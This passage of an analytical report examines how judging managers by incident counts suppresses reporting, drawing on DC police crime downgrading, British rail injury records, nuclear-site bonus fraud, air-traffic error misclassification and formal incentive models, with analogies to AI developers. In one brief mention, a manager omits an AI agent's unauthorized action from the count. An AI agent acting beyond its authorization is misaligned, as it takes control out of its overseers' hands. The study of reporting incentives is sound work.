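The anonymous Commander A described reporting a shooting of this kind as an assault. An executive assistant chief sent word back that it was endangerment with a firearm, and it was classified that way. Commanders also said that Smith required senior officers to hear about such crimes before anyone entered them in the records system. The lesser category could have been correct if the gunman was firing into the air, but not if he was aiming at someone. The executive assistant chief who chose it had not been at the scene, and worked for a chief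 who wanted the public total to fall.

Commander B described downgrading that did not rely on the new offences. Soon after taking over a district, the commander noticed a case in which a resident had come home to find the door open and a television gone. Officers had recorded this apparent burglary as an unlawful entry and a theft. Unlawful entry does not appear in the daily report either.

The evidence on demotions is less direct. A commander named Daniel Godin could not explain at a briefing why Smith had not heard sooner about a fight at a school. According to Commander B, Smith said she would rather he had made something up, and the next day the department moved him to supervise dispatchers. The department also moved an assistant chief known for speaking his mind to the technology bureau the day after he and Smith arrived late to a briefing together. Neither transfer followed directly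 from a rise in crime. As in CompStat's first years in New York, a commander could get into trouble for not having an answer. But one commander confirmed that people feared a transfer if their numbers went up, and that fear would be enough to create an incentive to keep the numbers down.

Five days later, the Democratic minority on the House Oversight Committee replied with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which uses the same eight interviews to argue the opposite. Asked about pressure to change offences to less serious ones, Commander D said, "I haven't experienced that." Commander F denied any pressure, even indirect, to use the intermediate offences more often. Commander B pointed out that a district that hid crime would lose officers, because the chief would send them elsewhere. Commander D also thought that police would previously have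 recorded most endangerment cases as unlawful discharge, an even less serious offence. If so, the new category led police to record many cases as more serious offences than before.

The Republicans had not released the transcripts, so readers had only the passages that each side chose. In those passages, only Commander A describes a superior changing a particular classification, which is weak support for the Republican staff's claim that commanders received such instructions on numerous occasions. The Democratic staff also overstated their case when they wrote that the commanders "consistently" denied feeling pressure to downgrade, since Commander A testified that there was always pressure to use the unreported offences.

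Some of the accounts that seem to conflict are compatible. Commander D denied being pressured to downgrade crimes but also told the committee that people feared being moved if their numbers rose. Both statements can be true, because fear can influence how officers record crimes without anyone giving an order, and some officers who are afraid will still record crimes accurately. All eight commanders agreed that crime had fallen since 2023, which could be true even if some crimes were downgraded.

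### What prosecutors and internal investigators found

Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, announced in December 2025 that her office had reviewed almost 6,000 crime reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She said that police had misclassified a significant number of the reports, which made crime look lower than it was, but that the conduct was not criminal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*.

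Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* quotes a draft of her office's findings, which The Washington Post had obtained. The investigators mainly blamed a climate of fear that they traced to Smith. They also wrote that witnesses had described deliberate downgrading in the years before Smith, and that the change under her was a significant increase in pressure.

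"A significant number" is vague, but figures that the committee's Democrats drew from the draft suggest a small problem, at least in the categories that the Republicans had emphasized. Prosecutors found six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified that way. These counts do not give an error rate without the number of reports checked in each category, and they do not cover burglary or theft.

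The department's own internal affairs investigators went further in blaming individuals. They finished a 554-page report in the spring of 2026, and the department proposed to fire 13 senior officials. MPD has not published the report, but the news site NOTUS reviewed a copy. According to its article *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*, investigators accused several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports, sometimes on a superior's orders. The disciplinary cases were still under way in July.

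The investigators concluded that Smith's treatment of subordinates had badly harmed the department, but they did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. She has repeatedly denied manipulating the statistics. Captain Paul Hrebenak, who had attended crime briefings under two earlier chiefs and found them constructive, told the investigators that Smith heavily emphasized numbers and wanted to punish people when something upset her (Washington Times, 2026).

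This is the strongest evidence from Washington because, like the internal report on New York's 81st Precinct, it comes from the department itself, but these are still accusations. Unlike the Republican account, it describes a chief who demanded lower crime and officials below her who allegedly responded by changing reports, without her having to tell them to.

### The unit that used to check the reports

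Mayor Muriel Bowser had asked the D.C. Office of the Inspector General for a separate investigation in December 2025. Its report, *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), came out in July. The inspectors interviewed 30 people, rode along with patrol officers and examined records from 2015 to 2025. They concluded that the department's controls for catching errors had broken down over a prolonged period, but they did not test whether the published figures were accurate.

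The department once had an independent check on how incidents were classified, called the Staff Review Unit. Its examiners were civilians and officers on limited duty who worked outside the patrol chain of command and did not answer for the incident totals. They compared each report's category with the officer's description of events and could send the report back for correction. If the unit and the reporting officers disagreed, a specialist within the unit had the final say.

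MPD disbanded the unit around 2013 without replacing it, while moving to a new records system and changing who was responsible for reporting. The remaining reviewers mostly checked that reports met federal requirements. Catching wrong classifications became the job of district commanders and their supervisors, who also had to explain the district's crime figures to the chief.

The department's later software, Mark43, let authorized users change the offence on an approved report without a second approval, and it didn't notify the officer who wrote the report or the officer's supervisor. It logged each edit, but nobody was assigned to check the logs routinely. The department's risk managers had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting.

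In August 2025, a supervisor told a dispatcher to file three calls under a single complaint number, apparently believing they concerned one event. The calls were about three separate burglaries close together, and the department recorded them correctly only because the dispatcher questioned the instruction. Staff said such cases were uncommon. An honest mistake like this lowers the count just as deliberate downgrading does, and a department without an independent check will tend to miss both.

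Newsday (2026) reported that the inspector general did not indicate any fraud or intent behind the flaws. This accurately describes the formal findings, but they do not clear the department, because the inspectors examined its systems and not individual cases. Some interviewees described supervisors influencing classifications to match the crime trends they expected or wanted. Staff also said they had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously.

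The department accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations and is building a new review office separate from patrol. But it declined to have that office compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, arguing that operators sort calls into broad categories and are not trained in criminal law. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General asked it to reconsider. The inspectors have the better argument, because a reviewer who reads only written reports will not find crimes that nobody wrote up.

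The Staff Review Unit had been gone for about ten years when Smith became chief, and weekly crime briefings had started even earlier, so neither can by itself explain an increase in downgrading under her. If downgrading did become more common after 2023, the added pressure is the most plausible reason. But nobody has published yearly error rates, so the claim of an increase rests on witnesses' memories. Few people doubt that Washington became safer in those years, and NOTUS reports that homicides have fallen every year since 2023.

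### Chicago's low error rate

Not every investigation of a CompStat department has found a serious problem. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's 2014 *Audit of CPD Assault-Related Crime Statistics* examined incident reports from 2012 and found that police had misclassified 3.1% of assault-related events, well under the 10% that the FBI considers acceptable. The department's CompStat reports also matched its main database, so nobody seems to have changed the numbers between the database and the CompStat meetings.

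The auditors did find larger errors in the figures the department sent to the state, which passes them on to the FBI. When one attack had several victims, the department counted it as one offence instead of one per victim. This left out 24% of the offences in the auditors' sample. The department seems to have misunderstood the counting rule, and the error did not affect the CompStat reports that commanders had to answer for.

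The 3.1% figure is evidence against widespread misclassification of assaults that had already reached an incident report. It doesn't cover the earlier step, when an officer decided whether to write a report and how to describe the attack. If an officer left out the weapon, simple assault would look like the correct category. The figure also covers only assaults. In the same year as the audit, Chicago Magazine reported that police had reclassified suspicious deaths as "noncriminal death investigations", as Eckhouse recounts. In one case, a woman's naked body had been found in an abandoned warehouse, with signs that she had been tied up and gagged.

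### England and Wales: following reports from the first call

In 2014 the national police inspectorate for England and Wales, then called Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, ran the kind of test that was missing in Chicago. It sampled what the public had told all 43 local forces, including recorded phone calls, and checked whether each force had recorded a crime when it should have. The forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, which the inspectorate estimated at more than 800,000 a year. The failure rate was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences.

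No audit in New York or Chicago has found that police left so large a share of reported crimes entirely unrecorded. This may be partly because the British inspectors started from the victim's first contact, while most American audits start from a written report. The difference does not show that British police were less honest.

The inspectorate then began repeated checks on individual forces, and by the early 2020s it estimated that forces were recording about 92% of reported crimes, up from about 81% in 2014.

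English and Welsh forces had not all copied CompStat, but many had spent years judging local commanders against numerical crime targets. The inspectorate thought this pressure had distorted recording in some forces and was fading. In its survey of police staff, almost two in five of those who made recording decisions said performance and other pressures were distorting those decisions. The inspectorate also blamed poor knowledge of the recording rules, weak supervision and heavy workloads. The government had dropped national crime targets by 2010, yet police were still failing to record about one reported crime in five when the inspectors visited. Ignorance of the rules and poor supervision can leave a great many crimes unrecorded even without targets, but some forces had kept local targets, so this does not show that targets were harmless.

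## Why would judging managers by a count reduce what gets reported?

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Social scientists call this Campbell's law.

In one example, Campbell compared Chicago's vote count with its census. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census.

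Campbell also had examples from policing, long before CompStat. In some police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. He wrote that President Nixon's crackdown on crime mainly corrupted the crime figures, as police left crimes unrecorded or recorded them as less serious. *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, an article about that period, notes that measuring changes in crime became politically important after "crime in the streets" became a major issue in the 1960s.

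Campbell's law describes a tendency, but not how much pressure it takes to make someone leave an incident out or what would stop them. To work those out, we need to look at the choice a manager faces.

### Reporting or hiding an incident

Suppose a manager learns of an incident that nobody outside the team has noticed. Recording it raises the count, and the manager pays a penalty, such as a smaller bonus or an unpleasant morning in front of the chiefs. Hiding it costs nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case the penalty is larger. Let c be the penalty for a counted incident, d the chance of discovery and h the penalty for hiding. A manager who cares about nothing else will hide the incident when

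$$c > d \times h$$

Suppose c is 1 and h is 10. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected penalty for hiding an incident is 0.5, which is less than c, so the manager hides it. At 15%, the expected penalty is 1.5, so the manager reports it. The break-even point is 10%.

Delay weakens the deterrent. If discovery would come two years later, when the manager may have changed jobs, a penalty of 10 might matter to the manager only as much as a penalty of 5 today. With a 15% chance of discovery, the expected penalty then falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the manager hides the incident after all.

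Most managers also care about other things. Many would feel guilty about hiding an incident, and a report can bring help, such as security engineers who fix the underlying problem. Let s be the value that the manager places on a clear conscience and b the value of the help. The manager now hides the incident only when

$$c > d \times h + s + b$$

With a 5% chance of discovery, scruples worth 0.3 and help worth 0.3 bring the right-hand side to 1.1, just enough for the manager to report. If the company raised the penalty for a counted incident from 1 to 1.2, the manager would go back to hiding it.

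A high count can be useful to a manager if it brings help, as one of the Washington commanders pointed out. Commanders have a reason to report crime if their chief responds to a bad week by sending detectives, but shouting at them discourages reporting.

In Mother Jones' *Just Like in "The Wire," Real FBI Crime Stats Are "Juked"* (2012), John Eterno, a retired NYPD captain who helped run the surveys of retired officers, says that after one CompStat meeting full of shouting, "you get the hint".

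Managers can also keep a count down by not looking for incidents. This is safer for them than hiding a known incident, because it is hard to prove that someone deliberately avoided finding one. A manager at an AI developer who cuts back on monitoring may never learn of incidents they would otherwise have to hide.

### Eckhouse's model: why monitoring favors safe work

A manager can also lower the count honestly, by preventing incidents, but prevention is slow and may not work. Eckhouse, who compared the 47 police departments, also built a formal model to explain why close monitoring can push people away from valuable but uncertain work.

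The model has two players, a supervisor and an agent, who could be a sergeant and a patrol officer. The supervisor begins by setting m, the probability of monitoring, and the agent knows what it is. Monitoring means that the supervisor looks at the agent's work before the agent collects any reward. The agent then chooses one of three options:

- **Shirking** means doing nothing useful, such as sleeping on duty, which New York officers call "cooping". It is worth ys to the agent.
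- **Guaranteed work** always produces a visible result. Arresting people for carrying drugs is an example, because an officer who stops enough people will find some. It is worth yg, after subtracting the effort.
- **Long-term work**, such as cultivating an informant or investigating a complicated case, succeeds with probability p and otherwise stalls, leaving nothing to show. It is worth yl on average. This equals pr − e, where r is the reward for success and e is the cost of the effort.

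If the supervisor monitors and sees no result, the agent receives a penalty, z. The penalty is the same whether the agent's investigation stalled or the agent did no work, because the supervisor cannot tell the difference. The table shows the agent's expected payoffs, using invented values of ys = 5, yg = 3, yl = 4, p = 0.5 and z = 10.

| Agent's choice | Expected payoff | No monitoring (m = 0) | Monitoring 30% of the time (m = 0.3) |
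|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking | ys − mz | 5 | 2 |
| Guaranteed work | yg | 3 | 3 |
| Long-term work | yl − (1 − p)mz | 4 | 2.5 |

Without monitoring, the agent shirks. Monitoring 30% of the time lowers the average payoff from shirking by 3 and from a long-term project by 1.5, because half of those projects stall. It doesn't lower the payoff from guaranteed work, which becomes the agent's best choice. The agent stops shirking but now makes easy arrests, although both the agent and the supervisor would have valued a long investigation more.

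With these numbers, no amount of monitoring gets the agent to do long-term work. The agent does best by shirking when m is below 0.2 and by doing guaranteed work when m is above 0.2. If long-term projects succeeded 80% of the time and were still worth 4 on average, they would be the best choice for any m between 0.125 and 0.5. Monitoring therefore does the most harm to projects that are likely to fail through no fault of the person doing them.

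Eckhouse classifies altering records as guaranteed work because its effect on the count is certain. An officer who changes a robbery to a theft knows that the robbery count will be one lower at the next meeting, while an extra patrol might not prevent any robberies. Exposure usually requires a large investigation by journalists or the government, and comes long after the meeting. She adds that CompStat strengthens the temptation to alter records by holding people responsible for outcomes partly beyond their control. A commander may have no honest way to reduce robberies within a week, whereas an officer who needs more arrests can make them.

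A manager at an AI developer could face a similar choice. Better safeguards might take months to build and still fail to prevent the next incident, while leaving an incident out lowers the count immediately.

The main model has no separate penalty for altering records, and yg stays the same however closely the supervisor monitors. That is realistic if the supervisor reads only the totals. If the supervisor also checks the reports behind them, an agent thinking of altering a record has to weigh the chance of being caught.

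Figures can also mislead when every record is accurate. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2021) models an officer who divides a fixed budget between patrolling and investigating. The officer earns a bonus for each crime that ends in a punishment and risks a penalty for punishing innocent people. The expected penalty is its size times the chance of review, the same calculation a manager makes when deciding whether to hide an incident. As the incentives grow stronger, crime falls at first. Beyond a certain point, crime and the share of crimes solved both rise, so the police look more successful while the city becomes less safe.

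Adamson and Rentschler (2025) later published a version with an experiment that varied the severity of the reprimand. Stronger reprimands reduced false punishments and did not change the amount of crime. This is some evidence that people respond to expected penalties. However, the penalty in the experiment was for punishing the wrong person, and someone hiding an incident may think differently.

### Why a higher cost of lying can lead to more lies

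An obvious remedy is to make manipulation more costly for the people who might do it. This can backfire, as Gibilisco and Horz (2026) show in *Juking the Stats*, a paper accepted by the Review of Economic Studies in November. ("Juking" is slang for manipulating figures.)

In their model, a potential offender decides whether to commit a crime, and an officer decides how much effort to put into enforcement. The officer then reports the outcome of their choices, truthfully or not. Other people cannot observe the officer's behavior directly, so the report serves as evidence of it. When he described a draft in 2023, Gibilisco explained that the officer may lie to signal having enforced the law properly.

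Officers gain from a false report only if people are likely to believe it. If everyone assumes that officers are careless and dishonest, a report of no crime will impress nobody. When manipulating reports becomes harder or riskier, officers have more reason to enforce the law properly. Reports of no crime then become more believable, so officers gain more from a false one. If that extra gain outweighs the extra difficulty or risk, they will lie more often.

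A simplified example, with invented numbers and the offender's choices left out, shows how judging managers by a count can reduce reporting. Suppose a careful officer's area has a crime in 20% of weeks and a careless officer's in 80%. Superiors see only the reports. Each week they give the officer up to 10 points, in proportion to how likely they think it is that the officer was careful. An officer who hides a crime loses 2 points at first, and then the department doubles the loss to 4.

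| | Hiding costs 2 | Hiding costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who are careful | 10% | 50% |
| Weeks with a crime, out of 100 | 74 | 50 |
| Chance that the officer was careful, given a report of no crime | 23% | 60% |
| Chance that the officer was careful, given a report of a crime | 3% | 20% |
| Share of crimes that officers hide | 14% | 50% |
| Weeks with a recorded crime, out of 100 | 64 | 25 |

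When an officer loses 2 points by hiding a crime, a report of no crime raises the superiors' estimate from 3% to 23%, which gains the officer the same 2 points. If officers hid more than 14% of crimes, a report of no crime would be less convincing, and an officer would lose more by hiding a crime than he gained.

An officer with a crime to report loses 2 points whether they report it or hide it. Being careful avoids that loss in an extra 60 weeks out of 100, so it is worth 1.2 points a week. If hiding the crime loses the officer 4 points, being careful is worth 2.4 points a week. The example assumes that one officer in ten will be careful for 1.2 points a week and half will be careful for 2.4.

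Now that half the officers are careful, superiors have more reason to believe a clean report. If officers still hid only 14% of crimes, they would gain more than 5 points from a clean report and lose only 4 by hiding a crime. More officers therefore hide crimes, until half the crimes are hidden and clean reports are no longer credible enough to make hiding worthwhile.

In this example, actual crime falls from 74 weeks in 100 to 50, but recorded crime falls further, from 64 to 25. Anyone relying on the records would greatly overestimate the improvement. Gibilisco and Horz show more generally that a policy's effect on reported crime will be either larger or smaller than its effect on actual crime.

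The backfire depends on officers becoming more careful. If only one in ten were ever careful, a clean report would be worth at most 2.8 points, so losing 4 points for hiding an incident would stop officers from doing it at all. The backfire also depends on superiors judging officers by the officers' own reports. If superiors could see directly how careful an officer had been, the officer would gain nothing from a false report.

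Gibilisco and Horz find that officers sometimes over-report crime, and that the same rules can lead to more than one stable pattern of behavior. Two companies with identical policies could therefore have very different amounts of misreporting.

### Four ingredients of CompStat pressure

The pressure CompStat creates has four elements: frequent review, severe sanctions, discretion in classifying incidents, and control of the record by the person judged by the figures. A company could adopt some of these without the others, although discussions of CompStat often treat them as a single pressure.

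All the explanations of manipulation above require that a manager can influence whether an incident enters the count. Some American sheriffs have an extreme form of this control because they also serve as coroners, and so can rule on deaths that their own deputies may have caused. *Policing Police Violence* examines this arrangement in connection with the under-reporting of police killings.

The manager must also have something to lose from a high count. If the penalty z in Eckhouse's model is zero, the payoffs stay at 5, 3 and 4 no matter how often the supervisor monitors. But the penalty doesn't have to be formal. The officer in Gibilisco and Horz's model lies to look like someone who enforces the law properly, and a manager might hide incidents for the same reason, even at a company that never ties bonuses to the count.

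Judging managers by a count can reduce reporting even when reviews are infrequent. In Eckhouse's model, the effect depends on the frequency of monitoring (m) multiplied by the penalty (z), so monitoring 30% of the time with a penalty of 10 has the same effect as monitoring 60% of the time with a penalty of 5. Some New York officers knew of altered reports before CompStat began, which also suggests that manipulation does not require weekly meetings.

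More frequent reviews could increase reporting if the reviewers look into individual events or send help, but would reduce it if managers were humiliated again every week over the same incident. Short review periods also produce small counts, so hiding one event can cancel a rise, as with the Bronx precinct's one extra robbery.

Managers can suppress an incident even when its category is clear, but vague categories make hiding safer. A manager at an AI developer who leaves out an agent's unauthorized action can claim an honest disagreement over whether it was "significant". If that excuse reduces the penalty for hiding from 10 to 3, a 15% chance of discovery makes the expected penalty 0.45 instead of 1.5. A manager who would have reported the incident to avoid the larger expected penalty now does better by leaving it out.

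A company could therefore review incidents in detail every week without giving managers much reason to hide them, if the managers' standing did not depend on the totals or if other people kept the record. Paying managers an annual bonus for low counts and letting them grade their own incidents could create a strong incentive to hide incidents, even at a company that never held a review meeting.

### Can professional duty outweigh the incentive?

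Many police officers and safety engineers chose their work because they wanted to protect people, and would report an incident whatever the consequences for themselves. This is a serious objection to any model in which people compare penalties. If managers value a clear conscience highly enough, no realistic penalty for a counted incident will change what they do.

A count can fall even if most managers are honest. Suppose that 100 managers each have one incident to report, and that the value they place on a clear conscience is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The chance of discovery is 5% and the penalty for hiding is 10, so hiding an incident carries an expected penalty of 0.5. Reporting brings the manager no help. If a counted incident carries no penalty, all 100 managers report. If the penalty is 1, the 25 who value a clear conscience least hide their incidents, and the count falls by a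 quarter although nothing has become safer. If the penalty is 2, 75 hide them.

Eckhouse argues that supervision changes people's incentives whatever their attitudes, and that even those who want to serve the public will shift to guaranteed work unless they very strongly prefer long-term work. In the numerical example, an officer monitored 30% of the time must value long-term work at least 1.5 points more than guaranteed work to keep doing it. An officer who values it 2 points more will keep doing it until monitoring reaches 40%.

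This answer works better for easy arrests than for falsified records. An officer who spends the day making minor arrests is still doing police work and may see nothing wrong with it. Falsifying a report breaks the rules, and many people who would change how they spend their time under pressure would refuse to do it.

A sense of duty is less likely to prevent underreporting when it is unclear what counts as an incident. An engineer who would never conceal a break-in might sincerely decide that a small breach didn't count, especially when that was the convenient conclusion. Serious incidents are harder to hide and harder to explain away. If judging managers by a count suppresses reports, minor incidents and near misses should therefore disappear first, and a company could keep recording its worst incidents accurately while losing the reports that might have warned of them.

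## What happens to accident reports when managers answer for accident counts?

Workplace accident records resemble a company's internal safety reports more closely than crime figures do. The injured person and the witnesses are usually employees, and their managers often help decide how serious the accident was. Investigators have found accidents missing or misclassified at Network Rail, which maintains Britain's railway tracks, at three American nuclear sites, and at an air traffic control facility in Texas. These cases came to light because something went wrong, so we can learn more from them about how reports disappear than about how often they do.

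### League tables and fear at Network Rail

Under rules known as RIDDOR, British employers must report certain injuries to a regulator. These include major injuries, such as most broken bones, and lost-time injuries, which are less serious but leave someone unable to do their full range of duties for more than three days in a row. In 2004 Network Rail began setting targets for its accident frequency rate, which is the number of reportable injuries and deaths per 100,000 hours worked. Each case counted equally, whether it was a sprained back or a death.

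In April 2010 the rail regulator questioned Network Rail's injury figures because the company was reporting about as many major injuries as lost-time injuries, which are less serious and normally more common. Network Rail asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported over five years. That was 37% to 42% of the true number in the two divisions with the problem: Maintenance, which mostly used Network Rail's own staff, and Infrastructure Projects, which mostly used contractors.

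The reviewers inferred this number from the major injuries, assuming 2.7 to 3 lost-time injuries for each one. At a ratio of 3, a division with 50 major injuries should have about 150 lost-time injuries, so if it recorded only 40, about 110 are missing.

The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of lost-time injuries to major ones. British construction firms reported only about two lost-time injuries for each major one, and by a rough calculation, using that ratio would cut the estimate by more than half. Two is probably too low, because construction firms are also likely to under-report and Network Rail's own ratio rose to 2.7 after the problem came to light. When Network Rail searched its files, it found only 76 more lost-time injuries than it had first counted. It said that many records lacked the necessary details and that it was too late to ask the people involved.

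| Lost-time injuries per major injury | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Second half of 2010 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The two divisions came under pressure at different times. Network Rail began using accident rates to assess its contractors in 2004/05, and the ratio in Projects was already low the following year. In 2006 the company suspended the contractor Carillion from bidding for new work, partly because of its accident rate. Some people in the industry believed Carillion had been punished for reporting honestly. Maintenance introduced a safety league table in October 2007, and its ratio fell sharply over the next two years. This timing suggests the pressure reduced reporting, but other policies changed in the same period, including how managers dealt with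 sick leave.

The injuries that went missing from Network Rail's figures were mostly the mildest ones that still counted against a manager. Company-wide, recorded lost-time injuries fell from 278 in 2005/06 to 145 in 2009/10, even after Network Rail corrected its figures, while major injuries barely changed, from 101 to 96. Reports of injuries too slight to affect the accident rate rose from about 14 per major injury to 18.

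The league table ranked 40 local maintenance units. Units gained points for actions such as removing hazards, and lost 50 for a lost-time injury. That loss was small, and a unit could recover it by writing a good report on the accident. But units also earned certificates for going 100, 200, 300 or 365 days without a reportable injury. Under the 2009/10 rules, missing the 365-day certificate because of an injury left an average unit 4,300 points worse off, in a year when the lowest-scoring unit had 28,400. An injury on day 360 therefore set a unit back far more than one on day 5, so the temptation to hide an injury grew as the streak got longer.

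Injuries affected the rankings less than staff thought. When Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 table without injuries, no unit moved more than nine places, but frontline workers thought injuries had the biggest effect. Their managers worried about finishing in the bottom ten, because those who did had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance every four weeks.

After each reportable injury, the manager of the injured person's team also had to travel alone to London to see the director. These meetings seem to have been group discussions about safety in general, but the managers expected a reprimand, and for some the journey itself was reason enough not to report. Staff noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

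Workers described section managers who denied overtime or gave bad shifts to people who reported accidents. Many contract workers were on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work, and feared that nobody would hire them again if they reported an injury. RSSB found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told anyone to hide injuries. The directors believed the accident rate was falling because of measures such as better gloves and a ban on certain knives.

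Some reports were missing because of honest mistakes. For example, managers often thought that an injury did not count if the person returned to work on light duties. In the summer of 2010, Network Rail explained the rules again to staff and contractors. Over the following months they reported about as many minor injuries as in the same months of the previous year (801, against 835), but the share they classed as reportable rose from 3.8% to 10.2%. We would expect a quick rise like this after a briefing if confusion had been the main problem.

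The reviewers nevertheless concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. They relied on an unrepresentative sample of 81 interviews and 36 people who contacted a confidential reporting line. The recovery does not settle the question either, because the company also stopped deducting league-table points for injuries that year, and everyone knew the regulator was watching. But some managers deliberately kept the leaflet about the confidential line from their staff, which confusion about the rules would not explain.

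The league table also had some benefits. Units did more of their work on tracks closed to trains, and section managers prioritized inspecting their sites.

### A bonus for low injury rates

The role of pay is much clearer in the case of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government. TVA paid safety bonuses to the Shaw Group, a contractor that did maintenance and construction at three of its nuclear sites. The bonuses depended on injury rates, and Shaw's own safety manager, Walter Cardin, produced the figures.

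According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013), Cardin, a safety manager at the Shaw Group, failed to record more than 80 injuries properly between 2004 and 2006, including broken bones and torn ligaments. Shaw collected over $2.5 million in bonuses based on Cardin's figures. A jury convicted him of eight counts of major fraud, and a judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. Shaw's construction subsidiary agreed to pay $6.2 million to settle the government's claims, according to ENR's *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit’s Improper Records*.

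It is unclear what share of all injuries these 80 were. They were the ones prosecutors presented at trial, and the subsidiary had 1,500 to 2,000 workers at one site alone, according to the Times Free Press.

Cardin said he had not known that the bonuses depended on how he classified injuries. Investigators found emails he had sent about it, and more evidence in his desk drawers. The bonuses went to the company, so a bonus scheme can give a manager a reason to falsify records even if it never pays him directly.

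The injuries he hid included some that would have counted as major injuries in Britain, whereas most of the missing reports at Network Rail concerned less serious injuries. A broken bone is hard to hide from the victim's colleagues but easier to hide from a client that receives only a rate calculated by the contractor. Some workers testified that, because of the fraud, they had been denied proper medical treatment or had to wait for it. The U.S. Attorney's Office said the fraud also made employees more reluctant to report injuries.

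Pay may have contributed at Network Rail too. Bob Rixham, a national officer of the trade union Unite, criticized the company's reporting culture partly because it had paid its directors millions of pounds in bonuses, according to SHP's *Network Rail’s accident-reporting system under scrutiny* (2010). RSSB's reviewers did not think bonuses had been a significant cause. The directors' bonus formula included no injury target, and the company cut their 2009/10 bonuses over safety mainly because workers had died.

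That is a good defence of the directors, but pay may still have influenced people below them. League-table scores counted towards local unit managers' performance ratings, which affected their bonuses. Someone at one contractor said a single reportable accident had cut the company's bonus by 10% to 15%. Contractors also feared losing future work, which could cost them far more than a bonus.

### Who graded the errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

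Air traffic controllers near an airport must generally keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If a controller's actions reduce the separation to less than 90% of the minimum, the event is an operational error. Managers at each facility investigate suspected errors and decide how to classify them.

In *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), Calvin Scovel, then inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, reported on the facility that guides aircraft around Dallas–Fort Worth airport. His investigators found that the facility's managers had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007. The managers had blamed only the pilot in 39 cases and had decided in the other 23 that the aircraft had kept a safe distance. Fifty-two of the events were operational errors, 15 of them in the two most serious categories.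 In the other ten, an aircraft had entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination.

The managers had some choice because readings from the facility's three radar sensors could differ by up to 300 feet. They often used a sensor that showed a safe distance and ignored the one the controller had been relying on, which often showed the aircraft were too close. Two managers told investigators that they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller.

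The investigators compared the facility with others of the same type. Between March and July 2007, 25% of the events that Dallas–Fort Worth blamed on pilots (8 of 32) should have been classed as operational errors, compared with about 3% (14 of 533) at the other facilities. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, even though eight is a small number.

Scovel concluded that the misclassification was intentional but could not establish a motive. He found no evidence that pay was involved. Staff raises depended partly on whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) met at least 27 of 30 national targets, only one of which was to reduce operational errors. The country had more than 125 such facilities, so the managers at one could hardly affect the result. He also did not find that senior officials had asked anyone to hide errors.

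The Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints, went further and said that the managers had misclassified events "in order to record fewer operational errors". The facility could benefit from a low count. In August 2007 it won an FAA award based partly on the number of operational errors. But the managers may mainly have wanted to protect their controllers, so this case is weaker evidence than Network Rail's that judging managers by a count suppresses reports.

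It is better evidence of what can happen when managers classify events in their own area. A quality assurance manager was supposed to check the classifications, but reported to the facility's top managers. They wanted few errors, and they wrote the quality assurance manager's performance evaluation.

Investigators had already caught the facility hiding errors once. The previous inspector general, Kenneth Mead (2005), looked into allegations of a cover-up there and, as Scovel recounts, found that since 1996 supervisors had been taking controllers' word for whether they had made an error instead of replaying the radar recordings. The FAA put three managers on performance improvement plans and promised two years of unannounced inspections. The managers then began to investigate suspected errors, but misclassified many of them.

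The last inspection took place in June 2005. After that, officials reviewed samples of radar data from their own offices and had the facility assess itself. The facility reported "100% compliance". Complaints from whistleblowers, including a senior supervisor in the airport's control tower, exposed the misclassification. According to Quality Digest's *Ensuring Proper Reporting of Airspace Errors* (2008), the FAA responded to Scovel's report by removing the facility's manager and introducing a way for controllers to report their own mistakes without penalty.

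Unlike the major injuries at Network Rail, many of these events were both serious and easy to hide. Two aircraft can come dangerously close without anyone being hurt, and the FAA required facilities to keep radar data for only 45 days. Serious incidents at an AI developer can also leave no victim, so a manager might be able to hide them unless someone else could see the logs.

### Do reward schemes usually reduce reporting?

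Research on ordinary workplaces is less conclusive than these scandals. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, reviewed schemes that reward workers for safety. It distinguished between rate-based schemes, which reward low rates of reported injuries, and behavior-based schemes, which reward actions such as suggesting safety improvements. It estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes and 14% had behavior-based ones, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012). Only 25% had any scheme, so at least a tenth must have had both.

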